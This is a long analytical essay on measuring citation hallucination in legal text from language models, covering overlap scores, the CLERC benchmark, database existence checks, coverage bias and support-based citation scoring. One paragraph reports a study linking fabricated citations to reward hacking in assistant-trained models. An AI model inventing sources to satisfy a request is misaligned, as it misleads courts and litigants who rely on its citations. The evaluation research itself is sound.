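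BARTScore measures how predictable one text is from another. It uses BART, a language model that generates one text from another (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021). Given the first text, BART assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of the second, and the score is the average logarithm of those probabilities. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A score of −3.33 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.6% per token. CLERC averages two scores, one for predicting the generated text from the judge's text and one for the reverse. For checking facts, Yuan and colleagues suggest a different version, which predicts the generated text from its source documents. They tested BARTScore on news summaries, translations and descriptions of restaurants and hotels, but not on legal writing.

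An invented citation should lower BARTScore somewhat, because BART can't easily predict its numbers from the judge's paragraph. But a real citation that the judge didn't use is about as hard to predict.

### A worked example

Suppose the judge wrote: "A court must read a complaint liberally when the plaintiff has no lawyer. *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 106 (1976)." This passage has 21 words, 13 in the rule and 8 in the citation, if we ignore punctuation and count "U.S." as one word.

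If we replace the citation with *Harmon v. Ridley*, 431 U.S. 612, 618 (1977), a case made up for this example, the two texts still share the 13 words of the rule, plus "v." and "U.S." ROUGE-1 is therefore 2 × 15 / (21 + 21), or 71%.

A correct paraphrase might read, "Judges should interpret pleadings generously if a party lacks counsel. *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 106 (1976)." Nine of its 18 words, the eight in the citation and "a," also appear in the judge's text.

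| Generated text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's wording, *Estelle* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge's wording, invented case | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| Judge's wording, *Haines v. Kerner*, 404 U.S. 519, 520 (1972) | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| Paraphrase, *Estelle* | 46% | 38% | 46% |

The invented case scores far higher than the paraphrase, although only the paraphrase is safe to file. The invented case also scores exactly the same as *Haines*, which is real and supports the rule. ROUGE falls when the citation changes, but by the same amount whether the new case is fabricated or is a real case the judge didn't cite.

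Smaller changes can do just as much damage to the text and lower the score even less. If the model swaps two digits and writes 429 U.S. 79, ROUGE-1 is still 95%. If it adds "not" after "must", which reverses the rule, ROUGE-1 is 98%.

The citation makes up more than a third of this short example. In a 200-word paragraph scored against a 200-word reference, replacing *Estelle* with the invented case would change six words and lower ROUGE-1 by at most three points.

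### Does higher ROUGE go with more hallucination?

Hou and colleagues write in both the original and published abstracts of *CLERC* that GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE scores but hallucinated the most. This result could suggest a trade-off in which a model that writes more like a judge also produces more false citations.

The table gives the F-scores for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, in percent, with and without the cited cases in the prompt.

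| Model | ROUGE-1 without | ROUGE-1 with | ROUGE-L without | ROUGE-L with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.87 | 26.82 | 17.93 | 24.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.68 | 25.16 | 16.86 | 23.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.48 | 23.78 | 16.78 | 21.89 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 16.82 | 18.33 | 14.81 | 16.70 |

There is little evidence of a trade-off here. With the cases, the four models' citation false-positive rates differed by only about two percentage points. Ranking the models by ROUGE-1 gives the same order as ranking them by false-positive rate, except that Llama 3 and Mistral are swapped. However, two random rankings of four models would agree at least this well one time in six.

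ROUGE-1 also ranks the models in the same order as citation recall. GPT-4o, whose writing most resembled the judges', was the best at citing their cases, with the highest citation recall and precision.

The scores without the cases are much better evidence that ROUGE is a poor test of citations. Removing the cases cut GPT-4o's citation recall from about 90% to 3%, but its ROUGE-1 fell by only about a quarter, from 26.82 to 19.87. Two paragraphs on the same dispute will share words like "court," "complaint" and "the" even if they have no citations in common.

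Even that drop wasn't all due to citations. The supplied passages often contain phrases that the judge also used. In the Cleaves item, for example, both the judge's paragraph and the passage from *Matzker* include "fair and meaningful consideration." A model that copies the phrase gains overlap whether or not it cites *Matzker*. The shorter prompt also lacked the instruction to cite.

GPT-4o scored higher on ROUGE-1 without the cases than Gemma did with them, 19.87 against 18.33. An evaluator who relied on ROUGE would therefore prefer GPT-4o's paragraphs, even though they cited 3% of the judges' cases and Gemma's cited 37%.

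BARTScore also changed little. Hou and colleagues report that the average rose from −3.52 without the cases to −3.38 with them. They also report that Llama 3 had the best BARTScore, but in their follow-up study GPT-4o scored higher, with −3.13 against Llama 3's −3.33.

### When acceptable analysis scores badly

Text-overlap scores can also penalize acceptable text. In the bankruptcy item in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, the model explained three cases that the judge only listed. Hou and colleagues considered the difference harmless, but ROUGE penalizes it heavily.

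The judge's paragraph has about 45 words, and the published excerpt of the generated text has about 270. Even if the excerpt contained every word of the judge's paragraph, its ROUGE-1 score would be at most about 28%, because the F-score penalizes extra length. Its actual score, counted as in the example above, is roughly 9%, although its citation recall is 100%.

A model could raise its overlap score on this item by writing less analysis. That might be the right choice if the court had already explained the point, but the score would rise even if the court hadn't.

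### Sorting harmless differences from errors

In *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, Hou and colleagues divide the "gaps" between generated and human-written paragraphs into two broad types. Intrinsic gaps are failures to follow the prompt or the earlier text. Extrinsic gaps concern the cited sources and how the paragraph uses them, and include both harmless reorganization and serious citation errors. The full taxonomy has 14 categories, but labeling at that level would have taken too much expert time, so the team used three labels for gaps and a fourth for paragraphs without any.

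The table describes the three labels and gives the percentage of paragraphs that received each one from an automatic detector. A paragraph can have more than one label.

| Label | What it covers | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic gap | Repetition, wrong citation format, informal style, or a structure that doesn't fit, such as ending the opinion too early | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Target mismatch | An acceptable arrangement of the citations and claims that differs from the judge's | 83.0 | 85.0 |
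| Citation content mismatch | False or unsupported claims about a case, errors caused by poor retrieval, and citations that are invented, unwanted or missing | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| Any hallucination | At least one intrinsic gap or citation content mismatch | 79.5 | 82.1 |

The team put up to 20 of its 40 hand-labeled paragraphs in the detector's prompt as examples and used the other 20 to test it. Of the three language models they tried as detectors, GPT-4o had the highest precision (80%) and Mistral-Nemo had the highest F1 (67%). The team then ran Mistral-Nemo on 500 paragraphs from each writing model, because running GPT-4o would have cost too much. The 80% precision therefore does not apply to the detector used for the results in the table.

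With only 20 test paragraphs, the detector's F1 of 67% could easily be off by ten points or more. The team also seems to have used the same paragraphs to choose the number of examples in the prompt, which would inflate the score.

Hou and colleagues think the true hallucination rate is above 80%, because the detector tended to miss intrinsic gaps. But they also report that Mistral-Nemo predicted too many gaps overall, which would mean the true rate is lower, so the direction of the error is unclear.

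The definition of hallucination matters even more than the detector's accuracy. For GPT-4o, 18 of the 80 percentage points come from paragraphs with only an intrinsic gap, such as repetition or a citation in the wrong format. A lawyer would want to fix these, but few people would call them hallucinations.

The label for citation errors also covers omissions. In CLERC, GPT-4o left out about 10% of the cases the judges cited. If an answer key has four cases and omissions are independent, about a third of GPT-4o's paragraphs would omit at least one case and count as hallucinated for that reason alone.

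The detector probably did not apply this rule consistently. Llama 3 left out about 37% of the judges' cases, so it should have had many more paragraphs with missing citations than GPT-4o. But the detector found citation errors in nearly the same share of both models' paragraphs. GPT-4o may have made more errors of other kinds, but it seems more likely that the detector often missed omissions.

GPT-4o did slightly better than Llama 3 overall and slightly worse on citation content. Hou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's higher false-positive rate in CLERC partly explains its lower citation score. But the citation gap is only about half a percentage point, or roughly three paragraphs in 500. Chance could also produce the overall gap of 2.5 points.

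The 80% figure estimates the share of paragraphs that contain at least one of a long list of problems, so it should not be used as a fabrication rate.

### Expert judgment and similarity scores

*CLERC* did not have lawyers grade the generated paragraphs, so it can't show whether people would agree with ROUGE. *CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgments with ROUGE for summaries of US Supreme Court opinions. Its reference texts were the Court's official summaries, called syllabuses, which a Court attorney writes and the justices approve.

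A small model, Mistral 7B, had the best ROUGE scores after extra training on thousands of syllabuses, with a ROUGE-1 of 48.1 compared with 45.1 for GPT-4 Turbo. But second- and third-year law students who ranked five summaries of each opinion, without knowing who or what had written them, mostly preferred GPT-4's. About 20% of Mistral's summaries contained at least one factual error, and the errors included a wrong citation. GPT-4's summaries were about as accurate as the official ones.

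Mistral's training explains much of this result, because the model had learned to write like a syllabus and ROUGE measures resemblance to a syllabus. A syllabus compared with itself would get a perfect ROUGE score, yet the students ranked the syllabuses level with or below the models' summaries on everything except factual accuracy.

The students' rankings covered only 33 cases, so the exact correlations are uncertain. ROUGE-L agreed best with their rankings of style, with a correlation of 0.47. ROUGE was also better than a GPT-4-based grader at predicting whether students thought a summary included all the relevant information, but worse at predicting whether they found it clear. Heddaya and colleagues left BARTScore out of their main analysis because its scores depend on how familiar the scoring model is with a style of writing.

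Scores that compare meaning instead of exact words can also miss large differences in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 737 questions that required written answers and compared the responses with experts' answers. BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words with similar meanings, ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717, while a separate score for factual correctness ranged from 0.309 to 0.451. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B had the same BERTScore, 0.712, but their correctness scores were 0.447 and 0.340.

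Two language models assigned the correctness score, but legal experts who graded blind produced a similar ranking. In another automatic check on a subset of the questions, only about half of the statutes and other legal sources cited by the models being tested were correct. The rest were the wrong source or did not exist.

Across the 15 models in this test, BERTScore's ranking had a correlation of about 0.68 with the correctness ranking. But its scores differed so little between models that a reader could easily dismiss the differences.

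The best evidence in favor of overlap scores comes from German law exams. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions to exam cases without knowing its origin. People working with or without AI wrote 30 of the solutions, and models wrote 15. ROUGE scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the reviewers' average grade, not far below the 0.76 for a language model's grades. ROUGE also ranked 12 AI systems in nearly the same order as the language model did, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

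German exam solutions follow a strict pattern in which the student names a rule, defines its elements, applies each to the facts and states the result. Good solutions to the same case therefore share many phrases and cite many of the same statutes. The human reviewers also graded with the reference solution in front of them, so their grades and ROUGE both partly measure agreement with it. Solution length explains some but not all of the correlation between grades and ROUGE.

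ROUGE did less well on other material in the same study. Its correlation with the language model's grades was 0.69 for model answers to the exam cases that reviewers sampled, 0.52 for a larger set of published exams and only 0.25 for short questions on legal principles. Nagl and colleagues also found that weaker models often wrote well-organized solutions based on the wrong legal rules, but they did not test whether ROUGE could detect such solutions.

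A US judge has more freedom than a German exam candidate in choosing authorities and organizing a paragraph, so the results from *BenGER* probably don't carry over to CLERC. Those results do show that overlap scores can be informative when the range of good answers is narrow.

*What the Scores Miss* (2026) found a related problem in a search tool that suggests sentences from past judgments to UK judges as they write. The suggestions with the highest similarity scores were often near-copies of the judge's sentence, and many received low grades for legal analogy. The study compared four versions of the tool on eight test texts, with ten suggestions for each. The version that a legal expert ranked first had an average similarity of 0.654, slightly below the 0.669 of the version ranked second. The test was small, relied on one expert, and measured similarity between search results and a draft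 rather than the quality of generated text. Still, a judge could mistake several copies of one familiar passage for independent support.

### What overlap scores are useful for

ROUGE takes little compute, gives the same result every time and needs no legal expert once a reference text exists. It can show whether a model is imitating a court's style, and a sudden drop in the score after a software update may show that the model has started producing text that is too short or off topic. It can also roughly rank models on tasks with a standard form of answer.

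A very high overlap score can be a warning sign, because a model that reproduces most of a hidden paragraph without being given the cited cases may have memorized the opinion. In CLERC, the average ROUGE-2 score without the cases was below 5%, so the models were not copying the judges' paragraphs on a large scale.

For tests like CLERC, an evaluator could remove the citations from both texts before computing ROUGE and score the citations separately, so that similar wording couldn't hide a bad citation. In the worked example, the text with the invented case would then get 100% for wording and zero for citation precision, while the paraphrase would get 9% for wording and 100% for citation precision. These scores still wouldn't show whether a cited case that is missing from the reference text exists.

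## Checking citations against a database of real cases

An evaluator without an answer key can look up each generated citation in a large database of real decisions and report the share that are missing. This check does not depend on which cases a particular judge cited, so *Haines*, which CLERC's scoring counts as a hallucination, would pass. The check also suits open-ended drafting, such as a motion that a litigant asks ChatGPT to write, which has no human-written original to compare against.

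Checking citations against a database of real cases cannot measure recall, because the database does not show which cases a document should cite. A brief that cites only *Haines* gets a perfect score, even if it leaves out the decision that controls the dispute.

Free Law Project's lookup service, which searches the 18.1 million citations in CourtListener, returns one of five codes for each citation:

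| Code | Meaning | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation matches a decision | The numbers are real, but the case name still needs comparing |
| 300 | It matches more than one decision | The case name may show which one the writer meant |
| 404 | The reporter exists, but nothing matches | The citation is false, or the database lacks it |
| 400 | The reporter is not in the system | The citation is probably false or misspelled |
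| 429 | The request contained more than 250 citations, and the service did not look this one up | Nothing until the evaluator submits it again |

A program that treats every code except 200 as a fabrication will therefore reject some real cases. Short-form citations can cause the same error. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an AI agent looked up "130 S. Ct. at 608-09," and the service searched for a case beginning on page 608. It found nothing because the case, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, begins on page 599.

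### A test of eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues compared eight OpenAI models released between late 2023 and late 2025 by checking whether the cases they cited exist. Each model had been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point. The team collected court filings known to contain AI hallucinations and worked backward to 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt describes the finances of a plaintiff who objects to a recommendation that she pay the court's filing fee, and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

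The models wrote over 8,000 case citations, which the team checked in both CourtListener and Westlaw. The share of citations with a nonexistent case or a mismatched name was about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is probably not due to chance. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much a result varies, gave a p-value of 0.001. But the two example prompts in the paper are variations on one objection by the same plaintiff. If many of the 92 prompts overlap like this and the bootstrap didn't account for it, the evidence is weaker than the number of citations suggests.

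Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web. They identify the models by names such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, which OpenAI uses in its developer interface. Models used through that interface search the web only if the developer turns search on, so the tested models probably ran without it. ChatGPT's website could search by late 2025, so people using it may have seen fewer false citations.

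The prompts may also have pushed the rates up. Liu and colleagues' example prompts all ask for cases, and the legal problems come from filings in which an AI had already failed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been further trained to act as assistants, but not in most of the models without that training.

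The newest model in the experiment is GPT-5.1, and the evidence on later models is indirect. In Manrique and colleagues' test on Colombian law, GPT-5.4 had the most accurate citations of 15 models, with 90.3% correct. But most of the citations were to statutes and other rules, and a language model graded them.

### How missing cases inflate the result

Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations, of which 10 are fabricated, and the database contains the cases for 80% of the real ones. All 10 fabrications fail the lookup, but so do 198 of the 990 real citations. The check therefore flags 20.8% of the citations, although only 1% are fabricated. Fewer than 5% of the flagged citations are fabricated.

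In general, let $h$ be the share of citations that are fabricated and $c$ the coverage, meaning the share of the real citations that the database contains. If no fabrication matches by chance, the unmatched share is

$$U = h + (1-h)(1-c)$$

The table shows how the result changes with coverage.

| Coverage | Unmatched if 1% are fabricated | Share of flags that are fabrications | Unmatched if 10% are fabricated | Share of flags that are fabrications |
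|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.8% | 4.8% | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 19.0% | 52.6% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50.3% | 10.9% | 91.7% |
| 99.9% | 1.1% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 99.1% |

If a database covers 90% of the real cases a model cites, a model that fabricates 1% of its citations gets the same score as one that fabricates 10% would get with 99% coverage. The less a model fabricates, the more complete the database has to be to measure its fabrication rate accurately.

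An evaluator who knows the coverage can solve for the fabrication rate:

$$h = 1 - \frac{1-U}{c}$$

If 20.8% of citations have no match in the database and the database covers 80% of the real cases cited, correcting for the missing cases gives the true fabrication rate of 1%. But if the evaluator thinks coverage is 81%, the estimate rises to 2.2%, and at 79% it falls slightly below zero. The correction is only useful when coverage is high or the evaluator can measure it very accurately.

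If the database covers two models' citations equally well, missing cases shrink the gap between the models but do not change which one looks better. The difference in their unmatched shares is the coverage rate $c$ times the difference in their fabrication rates. Unequal coverage is worse because it can make equally reliable models look different. Suppose two models each fabricate 1% of their citations, but one cites famous cases, 98% of which are in the database, and the other cites obscure cases, 90% of which are. Their unmatched shares are 3.0% and 10.9%.

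An evaluator who checks citations against a small collection of cases could easily mistake a newer ChatGPT model's broader legal knowledge for fabrication. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 citations from other documents, compared with as few as 105 for a GPT-4o model. Liu and colleagues warn that the less famous cases that newer models cite are harder to verify and more likely to be missing from public databases.

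Chance matches can make invented citations look real. If a volume has 1,500 pages and 300 decisions, each starting on its own page, an invented page number will be the first page of a real case one time in five. Comparing case names catches nearly all of these matches.

### How complete are the American databases?

CourtListener contains more than 99.9% of published US decisions that count as precedent, according to Free Law Project. Yet when Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, the lookup service could not find 2,854 of them, or 10.2%. The briefs predate ChatGPT, so the citations were almost certainly real, apart from some typing errors.

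The two figures measure different things. Lawyers also cite unpublished decisions, usually by a Westlaw or Lexis number, and most of the 2,854 were citations to such decisions. CourtListener may have the decision but not that number. Free Law Project's *I can't find something when I search CourtListener. Help?* also describes a gap in citations from about 2018 onward, because commercial publishers assign many of them and the nonprofit has to scan the printed books to get them. The relevant figure for an existence check is coverage of the citations that people and models write, which was about 90% on these briefs.

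If Liu and colleagues had used only CourtListener, and the models had cited cases missing from it as often as the lawyers did, GPT-4o's rate would have been about 11.3% instead of 1.23%, and GPT-5.1's about 16.1% instead of 6.57%. GPT-5.1's rate would then have been only 1.4 times GPT-4o's, instead of about five times. The models may cite fewer unpublished decisions than lawyers do, so the real effect could be smaller, but checking Westlaw as well was still essential.

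Westlaw has gaps too. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) found that about 27% of roughly 34,000 federal appeals decided on their merits in one year were missing from Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. In one of them, *Jones v. Gelb*, the court let a prisoner take to trial his claim against a guard who had pepper-sprayed him while he was restrained. The decision is available only through PACER, the federal courts' document system.

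Westlaw probably covers more than 73% of citations to appeals court decisions, because lawyers seldom cite a decision they can't find, and a model has few chances to learn about one. Gaps in its coverage are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 6.57%.

A complete collection of cases may be impossible to define. Free Law Project points out that it is unclear whether "everything" should include the tax, military or immigration courts, and that Lexis includes thousands of federal orders that Westlaw leaves out. Canada's free database, CanLII, comes closer and is generally complete for court decisions after 2001. But *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) notes that CanLII does not allow access by automated agents, so it is hard to use for large tests.

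### The same answers scored against two collections

The best demonstration of the coverage problem comes from Ukrainian statute law. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four models the same 100 legal questions and scored the 400 answers twice, changing only the reference collection.

The collection was a citation graph that records which statute articles each court decision cites, extracted from Ukraine's national register of decisions. A model's citation passed if at least one decision in the graph cited the same article. The first, sparse version of the graph, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. The dense second version, finished in early July, had 331 million records from 58 million decisions.

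Ovcharov averages the scores over answers, leaving out answers with no citations. The table also gives the number of unmatched citations.

| Model | Average unmatched, sparse | Average unmatched, dense | Unmatched citations, sparse | Unmatched citations, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% | 129 of 483 | 1 of 483 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% | 90 of 424 | 1 of 424 |
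| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% | 87 of 386 | 1 of 386 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% | 80 of 361 | 1 of 361 |

The apparent hallucination rate fell from 15–21% with the sparse graph to 0.1–1.1% with the dense one, without any change in the answers. Haiku had the best average with the sparse graph but ranked third with the dense one.

The counts make the rankings look even less reliable. With the sparse graph, Haiku had the lowest average per answer but the highest share of unmatched citations overall, 26.7%, because the missing articles were concentrated in answers with many citations. With the dense graph, every model had one unmatched citation. Nova Lite cited something in 91 answers, so a single answer whose only citation was unmatched would produce its 1.1% average.

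Scores by legal field were also misleading. With the sparse graph, Nova Pro scored only 46% on family law, while every model scored 100% on constitutional law. This happened because the graph contained few citations to the family code, and the scoring program accepted every citation to the Constitution without looking it up. With the dense graph, every model scored at least 96% in every field.

### Which collection was right?

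Ovcharov checked flagged citations against a separate registry of Ukrainian legislation. All 54 citations that the sparse graph flagged in this audit were to real articles. They came from a fifth system, LEX Chat, which the main comparison leaves out, so they are not direct evidence about the other four models. The table does cover those four models, and at least 382 of their 386 citations missing from the sparse graph were in the dense graph.

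The four citations missing from the dense graph were:

| Citation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Housing Code, article 393 | Fabricated, since the code ends at article 193 |
| Civil Code, article 1522 | Fabricated, since the code ends at article 1308 |
| Labour Code, article 210 | Real, but no decision in the graph cites it |
| Labour Code, article 261 | Unclear, possibly repealed |

That makes two confirmed fabrications in 1,654 citations, or about 0.1%. The true number could be higher. The program that extracted the dense graph from court decisions made some errors, such as including constitutional articles numbered above 161, the last real one, and a fabricated citation could match one of these errors. The program that read the models' answers also skipped citations to laws outside the main codes, so the test would have missed any fabrications there.

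An earlier version of the same paper reported the sparse results as a hallucination rate. Ovcharov already knew that the 54 flagged articles were real, but took this as a sign that the check was cautious. The rate also seemed plausible because it was close to the 17–33% that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial legal tools. But Magesh and colleagues counted answers with false or unsupported statements, not citations to nonexistent law, so the similarity did not confirm the rate.

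### Testing coverage by subsampling

The dense graph had more records than the sparse one and also included new types of citation, such as citations to individual laws outside the codes. To separate the effects of these two changes, Ovcharov simulated smaller graphs by keeping a random share of the dense graph's records and scoring the same answers again.

If each record survives with probability $p$, an article that courts have cited $k$ times remains in the graph with probability

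$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is 0.15%, roughly the relative size of the sparse graph, an article with 1,000 citations has a 78% chance of remaining in the graph, compared with 14% for an article with 100 citations and 1.5% for one with 10. Checking against a small graph therefore mostly tests whether an article is widely cited.

Ovcharov repeated this for 18 values of $p$, with five random samples each. At the size of the sparse graph, the simulated scores differed from the real ones by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The simulation used no information about the models' accuracy except their answers, so missing records can explain nearly all of the apparent hallucination.

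Every model came within five points of its full-graph score when the graph had about 9.6 million records, 20 times as many as the sparse graph. Getting within one point took about 96 million. These thresholds apply only to this collection and these answers. They could also be too low, because real collections grow by whole courts or years at a time, which can leave out entire areas of law. For example, the sparse graph lacked all six consecutive articles on customs offenses cited in one LEX Chat answer. Ovcharov did not simulate such gaps.

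### Can the scores rank models?

Ovcharov used a bootstrap to check whether the differences between models could be due to the choice of questions. This meant drawing 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculating each model's average, 5,000 times in all. If the middle 95% of the differences between two models includes zero, the test doesn't show a difference between them.

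None of the six pairs of models passed this test at any graph size. Ovcharov concludes that existence checks against a sparse collection produce differences that mostly reflect coverage, while checks against a dense one produce almost no differences.

The second half of this argument is too general. The four models had one unmatched citation each in the dense graph, so there was almost no difference to detect. A good database can show differences between models when they exist. Liu and colleagues found a gap of more than five percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and a much larger one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Ovcharov also acknowledges that a larger set of questions could reveal small differences between the four models, if any exist.

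### Scoring a search tool against its own collection

LEX Chat, a product of Ovcharov's company, searches the same register of court decisions that the citation graph comes from. A citation it copies from one of those decisions is therefore more likely to be in the graph than one that another model generates from memory. This makes the evaluation circular, because a system's score depends partly on whether it uses the same source as the evaluator.

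With the sparse graph, LEX Chat had the highest average match rate, 87.3% compared with 85.5% for Haiku. The earlier version of the paper presented this as evidence that retrieval improves legal citations. With the dense graph, LEX Chat matched 100%, but the other models matched at least 98.9%, so its lead almost disappeared. LEX Chat also gave no citations for 21 of the 100 questions, while the other models gave none for six to nine.

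The same thing could happen in a test of American tools. Suppose one assistant searches CourtListener, another searches Westlaw, and the evaluator checks both against CourtListener. The second assistant would lose points for every real decision it cites that CourtListener lacks. An evaluator can reduce this bias by looking up unmatched citations in a separate source, as Liu and colleagues did with Westlaw. If CourtListener were complete, using it to check whether cited cases exist would not favor either assistant.

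### From statutes to case law

Ovcharov's single-author study covers one country's statutes. A routine update overwrote the sparse graph, so others can rerun only the dense half from the released data. The coverage formula applies to any collection, but the size of the effect could be quite different in case law.

Statutes are easier to check than court decisions because a code has a numbered list of articles, which court decisions lack. If a code's last article is 193, an evaluator can tell from the code that article 393 does not exist. Ovcharov expects database coverage to matter more in case law, where collections are less complete, but did not test this.

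CourtListener collects decisions whether or not another court has cited them, whereas Ovcharov's graph contained only articles that courts had cited, so rarely used articles were especially likely to be missing. A model also has many more ways to get a case citation wrong than an article citation, because it must produce the right name, volume, reporter and page. The higher fabrication rates in Liu and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, and higher rates make existence checks more informative.

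An evaluator can measure coverage, the share of real citations that the database matches, by looking up real citations of the same kind, such as those in lawyers' briefs written before ChatGPT. If 15% of a model's citations are unmatched and coverage is 90%, the estimated fabrication rate is about 5.6%. If coverage is instead 95% for the model's citations because it cites better-known cases than the lawyers did, the estimate is 10.5%. When the two estimates are this far apart, the evaluator has to search for the unmatched citations elsewhere.

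A web search can turn up evidence that a case exists even when no free database has the decision. The agent in Liu and colleagues' benchmark of citation checkers could not find 2006 WL 644442 in CourtListener, but a web search found a federal court document that cited it. If nothing turns up, "unverified" is a more accurate label than "fabricated," because web searches can also miss real sources. The language model that Naboulsi used to check citations online became worse at finding real works partway through the study, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

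Checking citations against even a perfect database would miss most of the errors that Manrique and colleagues found in their study of Colombian law. Of 5,140 citations with an identifying number, their grader classed only 1.6% as nonexistent, but 45.2% as real sources that did not support the claim. An existence check would have passed about 98% of the citations, though only 53.2% were correct.

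## Whether the cited case supports the claim

In CLERC's air-conditioning case, the judge cited *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber Co.* for the rule that corporate officers can be liable as fiduciaries, the people legally responsible for a benefit plan's money. Llama 3's replacement paragraph cited the same page of *Kayes*, but for the statutory definition of a fiduciary, which the opinion had already given. The printed excerpt doesn't mention corporate officers.

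CLERC's citation scores don't measure whether a case supports the claim it is cited for, so they would stay the same if the sentence before the citation made an unrelated claim. Hou and colleagues warn that all three scores overestimate the quality of the analysis.

Llama 3 may not have misrepresented *Kayes*. A decision about who counts as a fiduciary could easily quote the statutory definition, in which case the citation supports the sentence, though the sentence adds nothing to the argument. ChatGPT more clearly misrepresented *Rimstat*, a decision on attorney sanctions, by citing it for the bankruptcy stay. Someone who read both cases would catch the *Rimstat* error but might well accept the *Kayes* citation.

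### Support-based recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) graded four AI search engines using the original versions of citation recall and citation precision, which require someone to read the sources.

| Score | In CLERC | In the search-engine study |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | Share of the answer key that the text cites | Share of statements that their citations fully support |
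| Citation precision | Share of generated citations that are in the answer key | Share of generated citations that support their statement |

In the search-engine study, each sentence counted as one statement. Annotators set aside sentences that made no claim about the world, such as questions to the user. They asked whether a reader would accept each remaining sentence if it began with "according to the cited pages". They then judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support.

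The invented paragraph below cites exactly the four cases in the answer key for CLERC's Cleaves item.

| Sentence | Cases cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts hold *pro se* complaints to a less strict standard. | *Hughes*, *Matzker* | Yes, both |
| They apply the same lenient standard to complaints that lawyers write. | *Estelle* | No, *Estelle* contrasts the two |
| A complaint must name the correct legal theory. | *Bartholet* | No, the judge cited it for the opposite |
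| Judges rarely dismiss a complaint before trial. | None | No citation |

CLERC's formulas give the paragraph 100% recall, 100% precision and a false-positive rate of zero, even though it misstates the law twice. The support-based definitions give it 50% precision, because two of the four citations support their sentences, and 25% recall, because only one of the four sentences has full support.

CLERC's scores can also be lower than the support-based ones. If a paragraph states only the lenient rule and cites only *Haines*, its recall and precision are both zero under CLERC's definitions and 100% under the support-based definitions.

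Partial support needs an extra rule. Suppose a sentence says that courts read *pro se* complaints liberally and don't require them to name the right legal theory, and it cites *Estelle* for the first half and *Bartholet* for the second. Neither case supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so Liu, Zhang and Liang count both as correct. If a third case supported the whole sentence alone, the other two would no longer count. The formula is

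$$CP_{\text{support}} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{partial}}}{N}$$

where $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number of citations that fully support their sentence, $T_{\text{partial}}$ is the number of partial ones that meet this rule, and $N$ is the number of citations.

Support-based recall would need some changes for legal writing. Liu, Zhang and Liang want a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic." But a judge who applies a rule to the facts relies on evidence rather than on a case. An evaluator would have to exempt sentences that apply a rule to the facts or accept citations to the evidence.

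On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements made by the search engines of early 2023, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. These figures are now dated, but one pattern is still relevant. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest ratings for usefulness, apparently because it often copied sentences from its sources whether or not they answered the question. A legal writing model could raise its support-based precision the same way, by quoting accurately from cases that don't help, as Llama 3 may have done with *Kayes*.

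Liu, Zhang and Liang also point out that a supported statement is not necessarily true. In law, for example, the support may come from an overturned decision.

The annotators took about four minutes per response. Checking legal sources would take longer and require people with legal training, so researchers have tried using language models as the checkers.

### Changing the case or changing the page

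Verma gave each model a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation had no page number. The task was to decide whether the citation supported the claim and explain why. The test used about 2,060 citations from CLERC's court opinions and 440 from legal briefs, all offered as direct support for a point of law.

Verma created errors by altering only the citations in a paragraph. In one example, a paragraph about courts reviewing election districts cites *Wesberry v. Sanders*, 376 U.S. 1, and the altered version cites 556 U.S. 1, a case about the Voting Rights Act. In another, only the page changes, from 134 F.3d 1458, 1464 to 134 F.3d 1458, 1467.

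The table gives the range across 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Alteration | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited earlier in the same opinion | 74–93% | Not tested |
| A different page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

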